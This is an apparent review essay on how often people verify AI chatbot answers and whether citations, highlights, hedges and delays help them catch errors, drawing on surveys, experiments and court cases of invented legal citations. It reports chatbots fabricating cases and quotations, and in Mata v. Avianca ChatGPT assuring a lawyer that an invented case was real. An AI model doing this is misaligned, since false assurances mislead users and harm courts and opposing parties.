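Even a complete record of clicks would not measure how often people check AI answers, because people may click for other reasons, such as to buy a kettle the AI recommended. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, the main reason people gave for clicking through from chatbots was that they wanted more detail (51%). But these people were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source.

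Similarly, in the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, we would expect those who distrusted the answers to click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to read further, but also mentions that clicking may lead people to trust the answers because the sources support them.

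Trust in the cited source also affects whether people click. According to Reeves, around a third of users in the Ipsos study felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and the same proportion felt no need if they completely trusted it. A respected newspaper's name beside an answer can therefore take the place of a check, although the name doesn't show whether the newspaper printed the claim. Ipsos also found that almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finished their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves attributes this to complacency, but daily users may also ask more trivial questions.

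Counting clicks also misses some checks, because a user can hover over a reference to read the preview, run a second search, ask a colleague or phone the shop. In Pew's data, about two thirds of all searches ended with the person staying on Google or going to a site that wasn't among the listed links, and some of those people may have been checking.

Many everyday searches don't justify opening a source under the checking rule, so low rates don't necessarily mean users are careless. The harder cases are those where an error would have serious consequences and the user knows it.

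### Researchers at work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Each participant worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then gave an interview. To avoid influencing their behaviour, the investigators didn't tell them beforehand that the study was interested in checking.

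Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust chatbots but used them anyway. What participants checked depended heavily on the task. Those looking for literature checked a lot, by following links or searching for the paper elsewhere. Those looking for ideas cared less about the source. Those who wanted a paper summarised checked the summary selectively if they knew the paper, and often accepted it if they didn't. So the people least able to spot an error by reading the summary were also less likely to check it against the paper.

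Six participants postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or some other output. There is a good case for waiting, since most of what turns up in an exploratory chat never gets used and an error does little harm until somebody relies on it. But checking may take more work later, because the researcher has to find the source and the context again, and by then the researcher may already have accepted the claim as true. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also warn that the postponed check may never happen.

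Others noticed errors and let them pass. One participant saw that a summary listed GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images, but decided that it "doesn't matter". They did check where a dataset came from, because the task depended on it. Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, looked one up and found that it combined two sentences from the same paragraph. The participant accepted it as correct, which lowered their estimate of p for the rest of the session, and didn't check the next two quotations.

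When participants did check, they often had problems. Links led to missing pages or to the wrong page. One person asked three times for sources on a little-studied topic and got invented references, along with the same two partly relevant links. Several tried to find a claim by searching the source for the chatbot's wording, which fails when the chatbot has paraphrased. One participant's search of a paper for "mind perception theory" found nothing until they dropped the word "theory". Checks could also cause false alarms. One participant, who didn't want reviews, discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. In one session the chatbot gave the page number of a quotation from an uploaded document, but chatbots rarely gave such precise directions. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in double-check function.

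The study can't show how often people check AI answers now. Most participants used ChatGPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud mainly reveals conscious decisions. People who read a sentence without considering a check won't mention checking, so the real share of unchecked claims was probably higher than the sessions suggest.

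### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have more to lose than most chatbot users, and they can quickly check whether a court case exists, usually from public records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that let anyone compare AI output with those records.

People still cite invented cases. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of similar decisions from around the world. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026). In the United Kingdom, a tracker kept by the barrister Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination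 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

These are counts of people who got caught, not error rates. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually fake citations. It leaves out other fake citations and other AI use in court filings. Nobody knows how many filings drew on AI and contained only real cases, but the number must be large, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. No database records the lawyers who look up a suspicious case and delete it.

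Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, as Hicks notes, but professionals appear too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who relied on a case that doesn't exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

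The checking rule suggests that lawyers should look up the cases they cite. If a brief cites ten cases and each takes a minute to look up, checking them all takes ten minutes. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour (an invented rate), that penalty equals about 380 minutes of work. Checking would then be worthwhile if the chance that the brief contains an invented case and the court notices it were above 10/380, or about 2.6%. This estimate leaves out the damage to the lawyer's reputation, which is probably the larger loss. Charlotin told AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", even though some still win on the merits. The estimate also leaves out losses to other people. A New York judge quoted by AFP pointed to the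 wasted time and money of the opposing party and the court, and the harm to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

The effort of checking is a poor explanation for why lawyers didn't look up the citations. It is a better explanation for people representing themselves, who may not know that a free database exists or how to read a legal citation. Lawyers more likely made the mistake of estimating p as close to zero. A citation with party names, a volume, a page number and a year looks like the product of a search, and before chatbots almost nobody came across a complete, correctly formatted citation to a case that didn't exist. In Biswas and Lin's terms, such a citation is only a signifier, but it looks just like something one could open. An AI response on a search page makes the mistake even easier, because the user did search.

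Some people also check in the wrong place. According to the court's opinion in *Mata*, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. He had some doubt, but he checked only with the system that had made up the case.

Courts have mostly responded with penalties and warnings, but some have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 amendment to court rules in the United States under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule makes it harder to plead ignorance, but a filer who is already sure the cases are real can sign without opening any of them. Requiring filers to attach or link to each case would make them find it, and would also give the judge and the other side an easy way to check it. Links to official records would be safer than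 copies. When the court in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the opinions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

Checking whether a case exists also catches only one kind of error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. To catch those, someone has to read the relevant part of the judgment, which takes much longer than a minute.

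## Do citations make people more careful or only more trusting?

The invented cases in *Mata* made a brief look well researched until somebody tried to find them. Citations in chatbot answers may also make an answer more believable to people who never open the source. If that is their only effect, people should accept more wrong answers when citations are present, but if citations help readers catch errors, as designers hope, people should accept fewer.

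Many experiments don't test whether citations make people more careful, because they measure trust. When most answers are right, trust can rise either because the citations impress people or because people have checked them. Nearly all the evidence is about links to whole web pages, not exact passages, map pins or official records.

### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For some participants, the address was for a page that a Google search had found for that answer, while for others it was chosen at random from the citations for earlier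 participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase was modest, at 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference between one citation and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but that increase is small enough to be chance, and they don't test it directly. In their regression, trust rose by 0.39 points with relevant citations and by 0.27 points less with random ones, which leaves an increase of about 0.13.

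The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations is probably mostly a chance difference between the groups. Participants could tell the two apart only by hovering, which they did for about 10% of the answers that had citations. Seeing a random address would therefore have had to lower an answer's rating by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27, but the answers whose random citations people did check still averaged 7.55. The comparison between answers with citations and answers without is more informative, though it is less certain than it looks because the regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

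A larger, preregistered experiment found a smaller effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 US adults to rate answers Google's AI had written for nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. The result for references held up when they tested it by reshuffling people between groups.

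The researchers also replaced one reference in some of the answers with a broken, invalid or invented one, and this had no detectable effect on trust. It was a mild test, because the other references stayed in place. For two of the nine queries, they left the references unchanged because Google's were already hallucinated.

People also seem to reward irrelevant citations when they choose between answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses about 12,000 votes by people who compared answers from two AI search systems. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, an AI judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In the model that predicted votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. These are correlations, and answers with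 many citations may win for other reasons, such as length, since longer answers also won more votes.

Experts may be harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how 102 researchers with access to the cited sources chose between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions, across 12,249 comparisons. When the difference in citation count grew by one standard deviation, the answer with more citations became 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. A similar increase in the variety of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the judges marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The study controlled for the length and content of the answers, but its data don't show how often the researchers opened a source.

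### Do people who check trust less?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Each extra point of trust was associated with a drop of 0.058 in the measure of checking. A check meant hovering over a citation number, which showed a web address but not the page, so it could rarely expose an error. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Some hovers may have been accidental. Of the people who saw five citation numbers, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, possibly because a cursor is more likely to cross five numbers than one.

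The paper's abstract reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but the data can't show that checking lowered trust. Participants gave only one rating, after they had read the answer and had the chance to hover over the citations. Distrust may have led them to check, as Ding and colleagues expected, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means not monitoring them. An unexpected web address may also have lowered trust. Or a vague answer to a hard question may have led participants both to give a low rating and to hover.

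One result bears on this only indirectly. After people checked a citation, even a random one, their trust in the next few answers didn't change significantly. So a strange address apparently didn't lower their trust in the chatbot as a whole, though it may have lowered their rating of the answer they were reading. To find out, researchers could ask for a rating before and after the check, or randomly choose which answers people have to check.

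Li and Aral, by contrast, found that participants clicked more when they trusted an answer more, though they spent less time on it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, people who trusted AI search answers also said they clicked more often. Trust probably has no fixed relationship with clicking because some people click out of suspicion and others out of interest.

### Links beside right and wrong answers

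Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with a preregistered experiment on 308 US adults. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each one, they saw one prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta.

The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of explanation, and whether it came with three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so half of the answers were wrong, but nobody told them that. They could click on the links, which led to real, relevant pages, but were told not to search elsewhere. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

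Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when Theta was wrong had rejected Theta's answer. Participants' accuracy on those questions is therefore the catch rate, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus their accuracy when Theta was right. The sensitivity figures in the table are calculated from these two rates and are rough because they pool all participants.

| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Clicked a link when Theta was wrong |
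|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 4.92 | – |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 5.47 | – |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 5.43 | 27.9% |
| Links and explanation | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 5.61 | 22.1% |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The questions came from books of surprising facts, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

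Links alone raised people's accuracy on wrong answers from 21.8% to 31.8%, and also led them to accept more of the right ones. An explanation led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as we would expect if it only made them more trusting. The criterion, which measures how reluctant people are to reject an answer, was 0.61 with nothing added, 0.55 with links and 0.86 with an explanation.

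The catch rate was 23.1% when the explanation and the links appeared together, barely better than with neither. The links still seem to have helped, since the rate was 17.2% with the explanation alone. But a fluent explanation, which chatbots normally provide, cancelled most of the links' benefit.

Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Some of that increase may come from people who had rightly rejected Theta's answer, but more than two thirds had accepted it. Confidence rose about twice as much when Theta was right, from 4.55 to 5.50. Links also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 47.1%.

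Kim and colleagues point out that showing links without an explanation can lower overall accuracy if the AI is much more accurate than its users, because people then reject more right answers. By their figures, links with an explanation lead to more correct final answers than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, which the experiment didn't test.

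### People who clicked and people who didn't

When participants had links, they clicked on at least one source 22% to 28% of the time. They were no more likely to click when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

Kim and colleagues planned in advance to compare cases where people clicked a link with cases where they didn't. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, and people who didn't were right 24.2% of the time. People who saw no links were right 19.5% of the time. Because people chose whether to click, the gap of about 13 percentage points between the first two groups may not be the effect of opening a source.

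Kim and colleagues randomly assigned who got links on which question, but participants chose whether to click. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing a comparison after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the people who click similar to the people who don't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked on all four questions that had links. Those 45 people account for 180 of the 318 cases with a click. If they were unusually careful, they might have rejected more wrong answers than other participants even without links. People who already doubt an answer may also be more likely both to click and to reject it. On the other hand, clicking could look less helpful than it is if people clicked mostly on the questions they found hardest.

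One way to reduce the problem would be to look at how the frequent clickers did on the four questions where they had no links. A better way would be to prompt randomly chosen participants to open a source.

Links were assigned at random, so comparing answers with and without them gives a fairer estimate, but it measures the effect of having links available, not of clicking them. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, links raised the catch rate from 19.5% to 27.4%. Clicking probably doesn't explain all of this increase. People who didn't click caught 24.2% of wrong answers when links were available. If links had no effect on them, they would have caught the same share without links, and the people who clicked would have had to catch only about 5% without links to bring the overall rate down to 19.5%. That seems implausibly low for people who bothered to check.

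The links may have helped some people who never opened them. The web addresses were visible and may have contained hints, and people spent longer on wrong answers with links (1.39 minutes on average, compared with 0.89 without). The difference between 24.2% and 19.5% could also be due to chance, since it is small for an experiment of this size.

*Show me the evidence* offers another explanation, that the benefit may come from the credibility of the linked sources rather than their content. Credibility could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, because the wrong answers had credible links too.

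Participants' comments are consistent with both more trust and more care. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. Another 45 said they had done so when its answer conflicted with the sources.

A different kind of citation, which links each claim to the data analysis steps behind it, also helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. However, they were rating the claims, not deciding whether to accept or reject them.

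### Source icons that nobody could open

*When Should I Trust This?* uses eight interviews, a survey and a large experiment to study two kinds of signal: sources and displays of the AI's confidence. The interviews suggest that the mere presence of a link can make an answer seem trustworthy. One participant said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Participants disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One wanted at least ten good ones, while another thought one credible source was enough.

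The survey covered 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly. Asked whether they verified answers, 94.7% said some of the time, 3.9% said never, and 1.4% said always. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the sources the AI had given. As with other self-reports of checking, respondents probably overstated how much they check.

In the experiment, each of 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water every day. Each screenshot showed one of five indicators or none. Three indicators showed the AI's confidence, one showed source icons, and one showed the icons with a sentence about how well established the answer was.

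The indicators made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with source icons 3.79 on average, compared with 3.66 for the lowest-rated display. No two displays differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was about 0.16 standard deviations higher with source icons than with a confidence percentage, but the paper reports no significant difference between the icons and no indicator. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63.

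Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The indicators no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while trust in right and wrong answers now differed by almost two standard deviations. This doesn't show that sources are useless, because someone who has just learned that an answer is wrong no longer needs a source icon, and ordinary chatbot users aren't told whether an answer is right.

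None of these ratings measures whether people check the answer. Participants saw a still image, so they couldn't open a source, and they had no decision to make that depended on the answer. The experiment shows how people react to seeing a source icon, but we can't tell from it how many errors they would have caught by opening the source.

### How both readings can be true

Citations can make answers more convincing to everyone who sees them and still help the few who open them. For every 100 wrong answers with links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a source for about 25 and rejected roughly 9 of those. They rejected about 18 of the other 75 without clicking. In total, they caught 27 errors, compared with between 19 and 20 without links. But they still accepted 73 wrong answers, 57 of them without opening a source, and their average confidence was higher than without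 links. A researcher who measured only confidence or trust would therefore conclude that links just make answers more convincing, and would miss the additional errors people caught.

Which effect matters more depends on how many people open the sources. Let o be the share of wrong answers for which a user opens a source, g the resulting gain in the catch rate, and b the loss in the catch rate among users who are reassured by the citation and don't open it. The overall change in the catch rate is then

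o × g − (1 − o) × b.

If users open sources for a quarter of the wrong answers, links help as long as g is more than three times b. The experiment showed no sign that b was above zero, since even people who didn't click caught slightly more errors than people without links. This is the best available evidence against the idea that citations only make people more trusting, though every source in the experiment was real and relevant, and the task was to judge whether an answer was right.

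Conditions are less favourable in everyday use, where Pew found that users of Google's AI summaries clicked on a source in about 1% of visits. In the small study by Ouyang and Narechania, users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. If users open a source for only 1% of wrong answers, and opening it raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points, the overall gain is 0.3 points. The badge effect would cancel that gain if it lowered the catch rate among everyone else by just over 0.3 points. No experiment described here could detect an effect that small. With a catch rate of about 20%, a reliable test would need nearly 280,000 wrong answers in each group.

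## Which displays get people to look at the evidence?

By the checking rule, a display can get people to look at the evidence more often by making it quicker to reach, which lowers c. It can also show which claims are doubtful, which gives users a better estimate of p. Some designers have instead made people wait or think before they could accept an answer. The experiments in this section tested links to web pages, quotations, and marks or wording in the answer itself, but not map pins or official records.

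### Where the sources appear

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of displaying the same sources. 372 people each used a chatbot that searched the web to help them write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. The chatbot's answers had small citation badges in the text, and each source had a card with its title, website and a snippet of its text. Clicking a badge or card opened the source. The table shows averages per person for a session of about five questions.

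| Display | Where the source cards were | Hovers on cards | Hovers on badges | Clicks that opened a source | Time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5.5 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 69 s |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the badge | 6.2 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 23 s |
| Footer | Below the answer | 26.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 41 s |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the sentence citing the source | 33.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 52 s |

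People hovered over the cards about five times as often when the cards were always visible. Some of those hovers replaced hovers over the badges, but the combined total was still higher with visible cards (36 and 41) than with hidden ones (about 23). Some hovers over the larger cards may have been accidental.

The extra hovering didn't lead to much reading. With every display, people opened fewer than one source per question, although the chatbot showed them about 26 citations in a session. People with hover cards opened 1.2 sources on average but had to cite at least four different ones in the essay, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them.

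People with the collapsible list read for longest because they opened more sources. They spent only about 15 seconds on each, compared with 18 to 20 seconds in the other groups. They made 4.0 of their 4.5 clicks on the badges and hardly used the list. With the cards hidden, clicking on a badge was probably the quickest way to find out what a source was, so some of the 69 seconds may have gone on learning what other people could see at a glance. This explanation is simpler than He and Liu's suggestion that deliberately expanding something commits people to reading it, and it fits these figures better. Reading time also varied widely within every group, with a standard deviation about twice the mean or more, which suggests that a few people did much of the reading.

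People don't usually open sources because they have to cite four of them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) report a similar experiment with 394 people who didn't have to cite any. Visible cards again drew many more hovers (24 to 27 per person, compared with 4 to 5), but most people never clicked on a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the figures for the same displays in the later experiment. Having to cite sources may therefore have raised clicks at least as much as any change of layout did.

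That earlier experiment also included a group who saw no sources. Their essays were about as long as everyone else's, and they asked a similar number of questions. Compared with them, people who saw the sidebar shifted further towards agreeing with the proposal they were writing about, even though they opened few sources. He and Liu think that keeping sources always visible may make an answer more persuasive. The difference may also be due to chance, since they estimated 72 such effects and a few would reach significance even if none were real.

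### When a preview is enough

Hover cards drew the fewest clicks in both experiments, and He and Liu suggest that people who can preview a source feel less need to open it. Fewer clicks are not a loss if the preview includes the words that bear on the claim, because reading them is itself a check. For the Mill Street office, a pop-up with the text "Registered office: 21 Mill Street" exposes the error without a click, but one with the text "Search our register of companies" does not. The title and website only identify the publisher.

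A low click rate could mean that users have found a quicker check or that they have stopped checking too early. In the repair shop example from the checking rule, 3% of addresses were wrong and a wrong one wasted 1,800 seconds, so a perfect check would save 54 seconds on average. Suppose a preview takes 3 seconds and exposes 40% of errors, while opening the page takes 40 seconds and exposes 90%. The preview saves about 22 seconds. Opening the page afterwards would save only another 27 seconds, less than the 40 it takes, so a sensible user stops at the preview. If the preview exposes only 5% of errors, opening the page would save about another 46 seconds, so the user should click.

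Some people check an AI's answer against only a very short preview of a source. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), one participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page gave the same answer. That comparison can expose some errors, but a title rarely contains the detail that an answer gets wrong.

We can't tell from He and Liu's experiments which kind of preview their participants had, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the answers or record how often the snippet contained the relevant words. A designer who adopts hover cards should at least choose a snippet that matches the claim, since many users will see no other part of the source.

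### Marks that single out a claim

Rearranging the cards still leaves users to decide which of 26 citations to open, and general reminders to verify the answer don't seem to help them decide. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People mostly chose to verify answers they already doubted. These were stated intentions, but they fit the checking rule, under which a reminder that applies equally to every answer gives the user no new information about p.

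A mark on a particular claim does give the user some information. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such marks with 26 professionals from film, television, journalism, games and similar fields. Participants had 20 minutes per task to develop story ideas about climate change, using an AI that quoted from 162 research documents. In one task, the quotes were plain text with a citation badge. In the other, a program compared each quote with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. Clicking on an underlined quote opened the document at the relevant passage.

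The average number of hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4, but this overstates the change, because 95% of the hovers in the second version were on the coloured underlines, which the first version didn't have. Hovers on the badges, which both versions had, fell from 3.5 to about 1.2. The evidence that the colours directed people's attention is better. The 18 people who hovered over both kinds of quote made 3.2 hovers per low-confidence underline and 0.9 per high-confidence one.

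People opened 1.8 sources on average without the underlines and 2.6 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number who opened at least one source rose from 11 to 17. The clearest increase was in visits of less than 30 seconds, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. We would expect short visits if the links worked, since someone who lands on the right line doesn't need long to read it.

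The marks were accurate. Of 1,340 quotes the AI produced, 84 got a yellow or red underline, and when Xu and colleagues checked these by hand, 79 were wrong. The AI had made up 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. A user who sees a yellow or red underline should therefore raise their estimate of p, the chance that the quote is wrong, from about 6% to 94%. A check that takes 12 seconds and exposes 90% of errors is worth making only if an error would waste more than about 220 seconds when p is 6%, or about 14 seconds when p is 94%.

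Nobody reviewed the green quotes in the same way, so the share of wrong quotes that were marked green is unknown. A green underline also shows only that the words appear in the source, not that they are true or support the AI's point.

Participants trusted the AI more with the underlines, rating their trust at 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 without them. Xu and colleagues hope this reflects better-calibrated trust, but they didn't measure whether participants caught the wrong quotes. They also changed several things at once, since the second version added the colours, the links to exact passages and a three-dimensional map of how the documents were related, although only six people clicked on the map. The trust result was one of 16 comparisons, with a p-value of 0.036, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

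Labels become less useful when every sentence has one. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 young adults received long AI answers and could make only five checks per answer. In one condition, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system ranked the most doubtful points and explained what might be wrong with each. People spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements with no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the ranked list. They also finished sooner with the list, in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8.

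People's verdicts improved less. Of the statements they checked, they judged 72.5% correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with U-Lens, when nearly every check was aimed at a real error, people judged wrongly about a quarter of the time. The marks got them past the early steps where a check can fail, but they still had to compare the claim with the evidence themselves.

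### From marks to better decisions

To find out whether marks help people reject wrong answers, researchers have to record what people decide. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues did this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), using a shopping task where people chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment shows that an unmarked error can mislead many users. Ninety people used either a search engine or an AI search tool that gave direct answers without sources. The AI users took about half as long per question (1.6 minutes versus 3.4) and did as well on the easy questions. On a question where the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

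In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red when the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw green highlights on the other measurements, and a third saw plain text. On the question the AI got wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. This is a large improvement, but it only brought accuracy to about the 50% expected from guessing between two cars.

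The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlights and asked the AI to compare both cars in a single request, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was likely to be wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 did so on either question.

However, the second query was an unusually good check, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. Anyone who asked again would probably get the right answer, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake. The study also used GPT-3, which is now out of date, and a newer model's errors may not come with such clear signs of doubt. People who saw highlights complained more about the lack of sources, so a highlight may work best with a link to the evidence.

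An earlier experiment found similar benefits in office work. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture turned ChatGPT's text into summaries of company profiles. Some participants saw possible errors in orange and a list of omitted information in blue. Others also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources. The sample was 140 people, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and the firm has an interest in the result.

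People without highlights missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They noticed 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people who saw orange and blue highlights and 48% for those who saw all three colours. Even with the missing information printed below the text, people failed to notice about half of it. The tool was hypothetical and people had helped to place the highlights, so an automatic version might do worse.

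Marking the parts of an answer that are probably right seems to add little. Purple brought no gain in the Accenture experiment, and green raised accuracy by five percentage points in the SUV experiment, or about two people in a group of 40. Green and purple mostly confirm what users would have assumed anyway, rather than showing them where to focus their effort, as red and orange do.

Participants in the Accenture experiment didn't report being more aware of AI errors when they had the highlights. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline, one of the researchers, who takes this as a sign of overconfidence. But the highlights may have found the errors for them, so they had little reason to think they had become better at spotting errors themselves. That would matter for anyone who later has to work without the highlights.

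### Doubt expressed in words

An AI can also mark a doubtful answer by saying it isn't sure. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and could use any other resource. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

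First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, not a significant change. People who had no AI did best, at 74.2%, because they weren't exposed to its wrong answers.

People didn't check the AI's own sources more often when its answers were hedged. In the first-person group, they clicked on links for an estimated 9.9% of hedged answers and 14.3% of plain ones, a difference that was not significant. But they reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of plain ones. A separate search takes more effort than following a link, but it may be the better check because it doesn't depend on the system that gave the doubtful answer. Some people may have skipped the links because they assumed that an AI that gave an uncertain answer couldn't have found a good source.

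### Making people wait or decide first

People can simply read past marks and hedges. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion immediately. People looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the meals. One design made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one showed it only if they clicked a button, and one had them give their own answer first.

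Among the 199 people analyzed, the three designs together reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. With these designs, people found the right ingredient for 27% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 8% when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Without any AI, they found it 49% of the time. The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that takes a second to click.

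This task suited the method well because the evidence was on the screen the whole time. Anyone who had a moment to think could look at the picture and notice that the AI had missed the rice. With a chatbot, the evidence is usually on another page, so a pause doesn't make it any easier to check.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three similar interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, whom designers may most want to reach.

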